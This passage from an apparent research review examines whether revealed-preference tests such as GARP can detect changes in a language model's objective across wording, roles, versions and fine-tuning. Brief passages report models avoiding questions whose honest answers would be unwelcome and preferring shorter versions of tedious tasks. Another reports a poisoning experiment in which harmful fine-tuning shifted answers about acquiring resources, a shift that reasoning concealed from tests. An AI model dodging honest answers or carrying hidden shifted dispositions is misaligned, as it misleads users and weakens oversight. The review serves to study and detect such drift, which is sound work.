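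These results concern completeness (the chooser can rank any two outcomes) and transitivity (the ranking has no cycles). If the chooser has compared every pair on a fixed list, these two conditions are enough for a utility function to exist. Checking triples is enough to rule out cycles, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. GARP applies to choices from budgets, where changing the prices shows how the chooser trades one good for another. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle and still violate GARP when dividing points between two goods.

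Mazeika and colleagues also tested the expected utility property, which holds when the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to satisfying it. GARP doesn't require this property. Echenique and Saito published a stricter budget test in 2015 that does require it, but according to Andrews, nobody appears to have run that test on language models.

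High choice frequencies can also hide more than one ranking. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings at random for each answer: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Each ranking is transitive, yet over many questions the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two definitions of transitivity that treat this case differently. Under "weak stochastic transitivity", majority choices must not form a cycle, so the model fails. Under the mixture definition, the choice frequencies only have to come from some mix of transitive rankings, so it passes. They collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten versions of Llama 2 and 3. Substantial evidence against transitivity was rare and appeared only in versions fine-tuned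 for chat or instructions. Passing the mixture definition is weak evidence of a single utility, since the model could have used a different one for every answer.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a model has to answer with one token, it chooses by exactly the rule in conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice, with the logits as utilities. Some utility therefore fits any set of probabilities over one menu of options, just as some utility fits any single purchase, so a real test has to compare choices across menus. Buchanan and Foster found that models were coherent about economic content, but that irrelevant features of the question also affected their choices.

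### When a better option loses

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test, and that real values should carry over to new cases. They took statements from the list of 500 outcomes and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They checked the results and kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. A model that prefers statement A to statement B should also prefer a stronger version, A+, to B. If it prefers A to B and A+ to A, but B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

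The test compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A series of seven win rates passes if the rate never falls as the statement gets stronger. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the series passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models could tell which versions were stronger, since they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time when two versions of a statement were compared directly.

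The average pass rate of 59.5% is less bad than it sounds, because a single dip fails a whole series. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of series would pass. The score can also be too high, because a flat series passes. A model whose choices did not depend on the strength of the statement would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its win rates were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of series with a statistically significant trend (58%).

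The study gives better evidence against the claim that larger models are more coherent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did best, and reasoning before answering helped more than size did.

| Series that passed | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help everywhere. For the Chinese model GLM-4.5, it lowered the pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

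The two studies may both be right about what they measured. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will often be far apart in utility, while neighbouring versions of one statement are close together. A model can rank options reliably when their utilities are far apart but not when they are close. This makes it harder to detect a change of objective, because a model may reverse its choice between nearly equal options even when its objective hasn't changed.

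### Choosing a task and then doing it

In both of these studies, the models' answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two work assignments from GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and began the work. The researchers stopped the model after 300 tokens to save money, but it had no information about this limit when it chose.

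In a third experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

These experiments test transitivity, again without prices. On the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of the pattern came from position bias, the tendency to pick whichever option appears in a certain place. When the researchers left out the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions and to a statistically insignificant −0.25 for the work assignments. They prefer the full results because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That describes the behaviour fairly, but cycles that come from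 position bias are not evidence that the model's ranking of the tasks has changed.

The 200 questions fell into 20 groups of ten, and each model compared questions only within a group. Even if a model's choices had no cycles within any group, that wouldn't show that it ranks questions from different groups consistently.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues compare their method to paying participants in an economics experiment according to their choices. Payment gives people a reason to choose truthfully because they want the money. Having to do the task it chooses gives a model a similar reason only if it already prefers some tasks to others, which is the question being studied. Even so, the method is better than hypothetical questions for predicting what a model will do when it can choose its work.

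### Training a model to pass

Standard training builds one kind of consistency into the signal a language model learns from. Developers collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, which scores answers to predict those comparisons. The usual formula, Bradley–Terry, makes the odds that A beats B depend only on the gap between their scores, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry assumption as strictly stronger than GARP. But the assumption constrains only the reward model, so the language model can still make inconsistent choices. The survey found no study that ran GARP tests on language models trained with methods that relax the assumption.

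Andrews proposes training for consistency directly. The developer generates budgets with random prices, records the model's choices, computes the CCEI and adds 1 − CCEI to the training loss. Nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. By Afriat's theorem, if the choices satisfy GARP, no other test of them can show that they lack a utility. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role in each batch of budgets. He also recommends describing the same budget in several ways, so that a choice that changes with the wording can count as a violation.

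In the base example, the chooser spends 20% of its income on the first good in period 1 and 80% in period 2, and the penalty is 0.2. Training could remove the penalty by making both shares 20% or both 80%. It could also leave the second share at 80% and raise the first to just over a third, because beyond that point the choices from these two budgets reveal no conflict. The penalty therefore doesn't determine which objective training produces or guarantee that the shares will become equal.

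Andrews expects the method to be more useful with more than two goods, since developers can collect as many choices from a language model as they want. Crawford and Tian showed that GARP becomes easier to pass as goods are added, so the test would also need more choices.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, raise three objections to the penalty. It may interfere with training in unexpected ways, and the developer must decide how heavily to weight it. It also relies on the CCEI, which a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues found to be highly sensitive to how the experiment is set up.

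Their alternative uses GARP to produce training data. They worked with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, and aimed to predict people's choices, not to make the model's own choices consistent. They simulated 50,000 consumers, each choosing bundles of three goods under 50 budgets. For each budget, they drew random bundles until one kept the consumer's history consistent with GARP. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2 on these histories and had it forecast the later choices of 154 people in a laboratory experiment from each person's first 35 choices.

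| Choices ahead | Average error, original Chronos-2 | Average error after fine-tuning | Average error, random bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31.48 |
| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 29.98 |
| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 29.95 |

The error fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over longer horizons, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. So GARP-consistent data can help predict the choices of people who are not fully consistent.

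But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GARP. The simulated consumers also spent exactly their budget each time, and a consumer with a fixed budget tends to buy less of a good when its price rises, even when choosing at random. Chronos-2 could have learned this pattern from consumers whose choices violated GARP. Fine-tuning another copy on random choices from the same budgets would show how much GARP adds.

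If a model was trained with a penalty for violating GARP, passing a GARP test still proves that some utility fits its choices in the test, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has a stable taste. A stable taste is one possible explanation for a high CCEI on demanding budgets when the model has had no such training. After the training, the penalty is enough to explain the score, and the model could have satisfied it just as well with a simple rule for dividing points. A pass is more informative if the goods, budgets and wordings did not appear in training, because the model then has to extend what it learned to new cases.

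Andrews's penalty also applies to one batch of choices at a time, so it doesn't push different batches towards the same utility. A model could spend 20% on the first good throughout one batch and 80% throughout the next, with no penalty in either. Detecting the difference would require testing both batches together, with budgets that cross in the right direction.

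## Do a language model's revealed preferences hold across wording, roles and versions?

Suppose a researcher tests a language model in March and again in September, and the two sets of choices conflict. The developer may have retrained the model in between. But an unchanged model can also give conflicting answers if the researcher changes the wording or simply asks again. It helps to keep four comparisons apart:

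- the same model, asked the same question again
- the same model, asked a reworded or reordered question
- the same model, told to play a different role
- a new version of the model, or the same model after further training

Only comparisons between versions, or before and after further training, directly test change over time, because only they involve a change in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Repeating a question, rewording it or giving the model a different role shows how much its choices vary while the weights stay fixed.

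### Asking again

A language model's answers are partly random unless the sampling temperature is zero. Suppose a model picks A over B in 30 of 50 calls in March and in 35 of 50 in September. Two sets of 50 calls to an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a "null test", which compares two independent samples from the same model. The average difference should be zero, and the spread shows how large a difference chance can produce. Kaplan finds that earlier work on changes between versions rarely included such a check. An exception is a 2024 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which reported large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. It also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same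 question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Given those rates, two versions giving different answers to 5% of questions would be weak evidence of a change.

### Changing the order or the wording

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts, covering every combination of ten deadline settings, three sizes of the later payment, eight descriptions of the situation, two styles of label and two orders. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later payment when the prompt gave no deadline.

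| | Later payment listed second | Later payment listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked whichever option came second. It chose the later payment 62% of the time on average, which could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting. If a researcher listed the later payment second one year and first the next, the model would seem to have become far less patient.

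Other changes had less consistent effects. Replacing the labels "a" and "b" with "x" and "y" barely changed most models' choices when the deadline was six months or ten years, but it affected several models at deadlines in between. Describing the chooser as an individual, a committee or the head of a household shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and had little effect on others.

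Some preferences are more robust. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing of their questions and added typos, GPT-4o's rankings of outcomes still correlated highly with the original rankings. But two rankings of a long list can correlate highly even if many outcomes of nearly equal utility swap places. Small changes to the text may also matter less than changes in how the question presents the trade-off, such as the reworded prices that lowered GPT-3.5's scores in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*.

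### Is it the ranking that changes, or its strength?

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster separated these two possibilities. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and scored the choices on six conditions that a stable utility should satisfy. For most of the scores, they averaged over both orders of the options to remove the effect of position.

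After that correction, the rankings were largely consistent. Every model was more likely to choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than one that was worse on both. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.

The models did much worse on two conditions that concern irrelevant features of the menu. One is reflexivity, which requires a model offered the same portfolio as both A and B to choose each label equally often. The score is

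1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 if the labels are equally likely and 0 if one of them always wins. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. This has no direct cost, since the options are identical, but it shows that position can decide a tie.

The other condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same when the researcher adds a third portfolio that is worse than both. The score is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the logarithm of those odds. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 means that they changed by about 17%.

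These scores can be misleading about which model's utility is more stable. A model whose choices are nearly random has odds close to even on every menu, so its odds can't change much. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return raises the log odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 but by only 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other term in their utility function held fixed. Dividing each D by these figures gives a shift worth about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and about 4.1 for Llama. The conversion is rough because the scores are averages, but it reverses the order of the two models.

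Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking stays fairly stable but the strength of its preferences does not, and that this instability shows only when the model is close to indifferent.

### Two ways to ask for a price

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separated random variation from the effect of the question's format. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two formats. In the first, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the second, they named two items with their prices and asked how much the second item's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

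Suppose a model says the person would pay up to $400 for flight A and $460 for flight B, and the listed prices are $300 and $330. A then leaves the person $100 better off and B leaves them $130 better off, so B's price could rise by $30 before the two flights were equally good. If the model answers $80 when asked directly for that increase, no single set of values fits all three answers.

The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers. Averaging 15 independent answers cuts random error to about a quarter, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to come from the format. They ran nine tests on each model to check whether one set of dollar values could explain all its average answers. Five of the models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

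The best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 2–6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, but by 19–45% for hotels. The two formats gave significantly different answers in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite items in only 2–12.5%. As in the portfolio experiment, the direction of a preference was more stable than its size.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they spend, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they also point out that people's own answers about what they would pay depend on how the question is framed. The results don't show that the models have preferences of their own, because the questions were about someone else's.

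### Assigning a role

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini different roles and had it divide a budget between two goods, in 100 runs of 25 rounds per role.

| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| No specialist role | 99 | 0.916 |
| No specialist role, second test | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

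Wen concludes that specialization makes choices less rational, and Andrews cites the study as evidence that roles substantially reduce GARP compliance. The fall in the CCEI supports this, but the violation counts don't, because the model with no specialist role also had 99. The figures are hard to trust because the two tests without a specialist role differ by 29 violations, and the one with fewer violations has the lower CCEI. Wen also lists GPT's CCEI in the 2023 experiment as 0.873, but that experiment reported averages above 0.99 in all four domains.

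Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether the model has a different utility in each role. Each role's choices already violate GARP on their own, so a violation in the pooled choices would add no evidence that the roles differ.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the effect of roles with a questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. They summarized the answers with a discount rate k, where a sum A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. Qwen3-4B's rate was 0.0025 by default and 0.0041 when it answered as someone with a heroin addiction. The higher rate lowers the present value of $100 in 100 days from $80 to about $71. In human data, heroin patients also had a higher rate than a control group (0.025 versus 0.013).

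The effect was less reliable when the researchers varied the later sum until each choice flipped. In this test, the heroin role raised Qwen3-4B's median rate from 0.018 to 0.033 but lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's from 0.057 to 0.002. The researchers found a flipping point for Qwen3-8B in only eight or nine of the 27 questions, so its medians are uncertain.

A model given a role is supposed to answer with that role's preferences, so different answers in different roles aren't necessarily a fault. A comparison over time therefore has to use the same role throughout.

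### Comparing versions

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 kinds of game. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The table shows how often models of the same tier cooperated.

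| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI Nano models | – | 15.1% (GPT-4.1) | 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| Google Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

Affonso reports a 33-fold fall in cooperation from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, which is a smaller model. Between the Mini models, the fall is eightfold. The fall doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's newer models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Four larger Anthropic models each cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time.

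These large changes in behaviour needn't reflect a change of objective. In a ten-round game, cooperating early can earn more points if the other player is likely to cooperate in return, but defecting always earns more in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and never in the last. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round. Both patterns are roughly consistent with maximising points under different expectations about the opponent.

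Final-round choices are better evidence about the objective because expectations no longer matter. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, when cooperating could only lower its score. Either it gave weight to something other than its own points or it did not account for the game ending. Affonso leaves both possibilities open.

A change in order effects between versions can also look like a change in preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release of the same size that answers without a separate reasoning stage. The table compares the later release with Qwen3-4B in non-reasoning mode. "Same answer" is the share of choices that stayed the same when the options swapped places.

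| Deadline | Later payment, original | Later payment, 2507 | Same answer, original | Same answer, 2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 98% | 92% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 83% | 6% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a five-year deadline, the share choosing the later payment fell from 92% in the older model to 53% in the newer one. This drop may reflect the order of the options rather than a stronger preference for the earlier payment, since the newer model's answer almost always depended on that order and it mostly picked the option listed first. Where order had little effect on either model, the two versions made nearly the same choices.

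Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that all 20 of the models they tested had similar preferences over questions and work tasks. That makes large changes in these preferences between versions of a model less likely, although the study didn't track any model through an update.

No published study appears to have run a pooled GARP test on two versions of the same language model. The existing budget experiments test each model separately, so two versions could both pass while maximizing different utilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes revealed-preference results for language models as sensitive to the version, but a score such as the CCEI measures how consistent each version's choices are, not whether the versions share a utility.

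### Changes behind an unchanged name

Researchers who use a model over the internet can't always tell whether it has changed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports a shopping experiment run in early August 2025 and repeated with the same prompt in late September. Each time, the researchers estimated how a product's position, badges and other attributes affected the models' choices. Comparing the two sets of estimates is a parametric stability test of the kind economists used on meat demand. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for products in the top row grew significantly.

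A model's judgements can change even when researchers request a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared moral judgements from the same fixed version in June and August. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved while another was unchanged, so a single overall score could have missed the difference. How often the model reasoned before answering had also changed. The paper concludes that fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the provider can still alter the software that runs the model.

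In a more extreme case, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. A measure of how strongly the evaluator influenced the agents' preferences averaged about 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, eight runs with the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o all gave exactly zero. The study calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation", but changes in the provider's software could have had the same effect, and a technical fault could also have produced exactly zero in every run.

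### Training a known change into a model

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, lets researchers change a model deliberately and check whether their test detects it. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's portfolio choices with the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose β was about 0.009, towards two lower values.

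| Target β | Estimated β after training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Such changes are large enough to reverse choices. For example, one portfolio might return 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 10% with a standard deviation of 25%. With a β of 0.009, their utilities are about 4.8 and 3.5, so the safer portfolio is the better choice. Halving β to 0.0045 changes the utilities to about 5.4 and 6.7, which makes the riskier portfolio the better choice.

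The estimates come from portfolio pairs that the model had not seen in training. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are about 4.3 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors away from the targets. The misses are still small in practical terms, at 13% and 1.3% of the targets. The experiment shows that the method can recover a known objective in a favourable case, when the researcher estimates with the same formula used in training. The training also made the model much less sensitive to position, so not every difference between the original and fine-tuned models reflects a change in β.

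Kaplan's experiment shows how a test can miss a change in a model, though it did not measure a utility function. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varied the share that was subtly harmful, and tested how the resulting models answered questions about matters such as gaining extra resources for themselves. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did readings of its internal activations.

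When a preference test finds no change between versions, that finding may hold only for the reasoning setting the test used. Kaplan recommends testing models both with and without reasoning. The results come from one small reasoning model and deliberately harmful training, so ordinary updates may have different effects.

### Steering a model towards a stated objective

Researchers can also try to change a model's objective through the prompt alone. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* For each patient, a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They assumed that a false positive, a false negative and a deferral each carry a penalty, and estimated the ratios of these penalties from the model's choices.

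To do this, they also needed to know how likely the model thought the disease was. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. At a probability of 10%, ruling out the disease has an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than the loss from deferring. If the loss for a false negative doubles to 8, the expected loss becomes 0.8 and the model should defer. But it should also defer if the loss stays at 4 and the probability rises to 15%, because the expected loss is then 0.6. Without the probability, the researchers couldn't tell whether the objective or the belief had changed, so they asked the model for it in a separate conversation.

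The models tested were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best choice under different sets of costs.

| | Costs the model reported in general | Costs estimated from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
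| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The estimated costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to these decisions. Still, the gap is large for three of the models, so asking a model what it values is a poor substitute for observing its choices.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use and estimated the ratios again. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to come close to the target, Llama the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 the most likely to move the wrong way.

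Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could predict how much the instructions would improve the models' decisions. Predictions that assumed each model would adopt the stated costs correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56, while predictions from the costs estimated after the instruction correlated at 0.91. They take this as evidence that the models only partly adopted the stated costs. That is plausible, but a high correlation was easier to obtain in the second case because the costs were fitted to the same decisions they were used to predict.

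Another intervention, giving the models the true probability of disease, should have changed only their beliefs, but the estimated costs changed too. This is a more serious problem for detecting changes of objective. Predictions that held the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements.

The estimated costs shifted even when the only change to the prompt was the addition of a probability that the same model had given earlier. Without a probability in the prompt, some models deferred almost every time, which implied that deferral had almost no cost. With one, they made more diagnoses, so deferral appeared more costly. Some of the shift may be estimation error, since the choices of a model that nearly always defers give little information about how it weighs the two kinds of mistake. But a researcher who saw only the two sets of choices could easily mistake the effect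 of the added probability for a change in the model's objective.

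## What does passing or failing show about a change of objective?

A pooled pass means that some utility function fits the choices of both periods, but the chooser may still have had a different objective in each, like the Cobb–Douglas chooser whose shifts went undetected. How strongly a pass counts against a change depends on how likely that change was to cause a failure.

A researcher can use simulation to estimate how strongly a pass counts as evidence against a change in tastes. Suppose that, on the budgets used, a chooser with stable tastes and realistic noise would pass 80% of the time, and a chooser whose tastes had changed by a certain amount would pass 10% of the time. A pass is then eight times as likely without the change as with it, so it is fairly strong evidence against the change. If the changed chooser would instead pass 75% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence. These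 figures apply only to the change the researcher simulated.

With the first set of figures, a failure is 4.5 times as likely if tastes changed as if they didn't (90% against 20%). But that calculation includes only two explanations for a failure, a taste change and noise, and there are others.

### How a stable objective can fail

Failing the test on pooled data rules out a single utility over the goods as the researcher described them. In the base example, the chooser bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and then (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each row of the table describes a chooser who has a fixed objective and makes exactly these purchases.

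| Fixed objective | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the expected logarithm of the payoff from two bets | Thinks rain is 20% likely | Thinks rain is 80% likely |
| Maximize x₁^0.8 · x₂^0.2 | May buy at most 2 units of the first good | No limit |
| Buy twice as much of whichever good is dearer | Second good is dearer | First good is dearer |

In the first row, a unit of the first good pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and a unit of the second pays 1 if it stays dry. A chooser with this objective spends a share of its income equal to the chance of rain on the first good. When a new forecast raises that chance from 20% to 80%, the share rises with it, even though the chooser's attitude to money stays the same.

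The chooser in the second row would like to buy (8, 1) in period 1, but because of the limit it buys only 2 units of the first good and spends the remaining 8 of its budget on the second. A language model could face a limit like this if its provider added a hidden instruction to every conversation. The third chooser might be a buyer who likes to show off. Its aim is constant but concerns prices, which a utility function over bundles doesn't include.

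Greater skill or misread prices can produce the same two purchases as a change in taste. A researcher can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone and needs other information, such as the chooser's forecast or the provider's instructions.

### What the order of the choices adds

GARP does not use the dates of the choices, but the dates can rule out some explanations. Ferreira and Gravel (2017), in *Choice with Time*, derive a test for a chooser who changes preferences at most once. Someone who picks meat over vegetables on Monday and Tuesday and vegetables over meat on Wednesday may have become a vegetarian, but someone who picks meat, then vegetables, then meat again must have changed preferences twice. The two records look equally inconsistent without the dates.

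The test also limits when the change could have happened. If we add choices one at a time from the earliest onward, the new preference must have begun by the time a conflict appears. If we instead start with the latest choice and work backward, the new preference must have begun after the choice that creates a conflict. Every date between these limits fits the data equally well, and if no date is left, a single change can't explain the record.

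Ferreira and Gravel also characterize two explanations in which preferences stay the same. One is learning by trial and error. A diner who chooses chicken, then beef, then chicken at every later meal may only have been finding out which tastes better. If the diner tries both, chooses chicken again, and then goes back to beef, trial and error no longer explains the choices. The other explanation is inertia, where the chooser sometimes repeats the previous choice instead of taking the best option.

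Both are possible when a language model answers many questions in one conversation. Starting a new conversation for each question rules out both if the model has no other memory of its earlier answers.

### A pooled test for two versions of a model

A researcher who compares two versions of a language model can control far more than an economist with shopping records can. A careful test would have these steps:

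1. Choose the budgets before seeing any answers, and give both versions the same ones. The budgets must cross, and relative prices should vary in both directions. Simulate the taste changes of interest to check that these budgets would expose them.
2. Keep the role, the instructions, the temperature and the reasoning setting the same. Use several wordings, and give both versions all of them.
3. Ask every question many times in separate conversations, alternating between the versions so that any change in the provider's software affects both.
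4. Check GARP and compute the CCEI for each version's choices, and then for the pool.
5. Reshuffle the version labels to find out how often chance alone would divide the choices into two groups as consistent as the real ones.
6. Compare the two versions' choices on each budget directly.

Andrews suggests letting a second model propose new problems based on earlier results, to find violations more efficiently. If the test compares two versions, that search has to end before step 1. Otherwise it may produce budgets that expose the weaknesses of one version and make it look less consistent than the other.

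The repetition in step 3 is an advantage over studies of people, who would remember the question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a researcher can ask a language model the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations and so estimate its choice probabilities directly.

Repeated runs matter because noise lowers the pooled score even if nothing has changed. Adding choices to a dataset can never raise its CCEI, since every old conflict remains and new ones may appear. A pool of two versions is twice as large as either version's own record, so it will usually score a little lower. A fair comparison uses a pool of the same size from one version. Suppose each version scores 0.99 alone and the pool of both scores 0.95. If two separate runs of the old version also score 0.95 when pooled, there is no sign of a change. If they score 0.985,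 choices conflict more between the two versions than between runs of the old one.

### Reshuffling the labels

Reshuffling the version labels turns this comparison into a formal test. A sensible test statistic is the lower of the two groups' CCEIs. If the two versions have different tastes, the real labels divide the choices into two consistent groups, while most random labels mix the versions' choices and tend to make the groups less consistent. The pooled CCEI can't be the statistic because relabeling the choices doesn't change it.

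Suppose the old version always spends 20% of its income on the first good and the new version always spends 80%. Each version faces each of the two budgets in the base example three times.

| | Old version buys | New version buys |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2), income 10 | (2, 4) | (8, 1) |
| Prices (2, 1), income 10 | (1, 8) | (4, 2) |

Each version passes GARP on its own. A group of choices fails only if it contains both (2, 4) and (4, 2). On each budget there are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, so there are 400 ways to assign the labels. Both groups pass in only two of these, the real assignment and the same assignment with the labels swapped. Labels assigned at random would therefore produce two passing groups 0.5% of the time.

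If each version gave only one answer per budget, there would be only four ways to assign the labels, and both groups would pass in two of them. The pooled GARP check would still fail, but reshuffling the labels would give a p-value of 50%.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If answers to the same wording resemble each other, the labels should be swapped for a whole wording at once. Ten wordings allow 1,024 such swaps, still enough to detect a clear difference.

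### Changes that only a direct comparison finds

Now suppose the old version spends 40% of its income on the first good and the new version spends 60%. On the first budget they buy (4, 3) and (6, 2), and on the second they buy (2, 6) and (3, 4). The two versions choose differently on both budgets, yet their pooled choices pass GARP. The utility function min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂) gives all four bundles a value of 10, the highest available on either budget, so a single chooser indifferent between them could have made all four choices.

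GARP does not detect the change because it allows ties, and two bundles that each use up the same budget cost the same. SARP would reject the pooled choices, but it would also reject an unchanged model that gave two slightly different answers to the same question, so it is useless for noisy choices.

The direct comparison tests only whether the two versions answer the same question differently more often than chance would explain. It should use the whole distribution of answers, not just the average, because a version that always spends 50% has the same average as one that alternates between 20% and 80%.

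If the versions make the same choices on every budget, pooling their choices creates no new conflicts. So when the budgets are identical, comparing the choices directly is enough to detect a change. GARP helps interpret the change by showing whether a single utility could explain both sets of choices. The table lists the possible results, where "fails" means a failure larger than noise would explain.

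| Each version alone | Pool | Choices on identical budgets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Same | No sign of a change on these budgets |
| Passes | Passes | Different | Behaviour changed, but one utility with ties could explain both versions |
| Passes | Fails | Different | No single utility over the listed goods explains both versions |
| At least one fails | Fails | Same | The versions share the same inconsistency |
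| At least one fails | Fails | Different | Behaviour changed, but GARP can't show whether a utility did |

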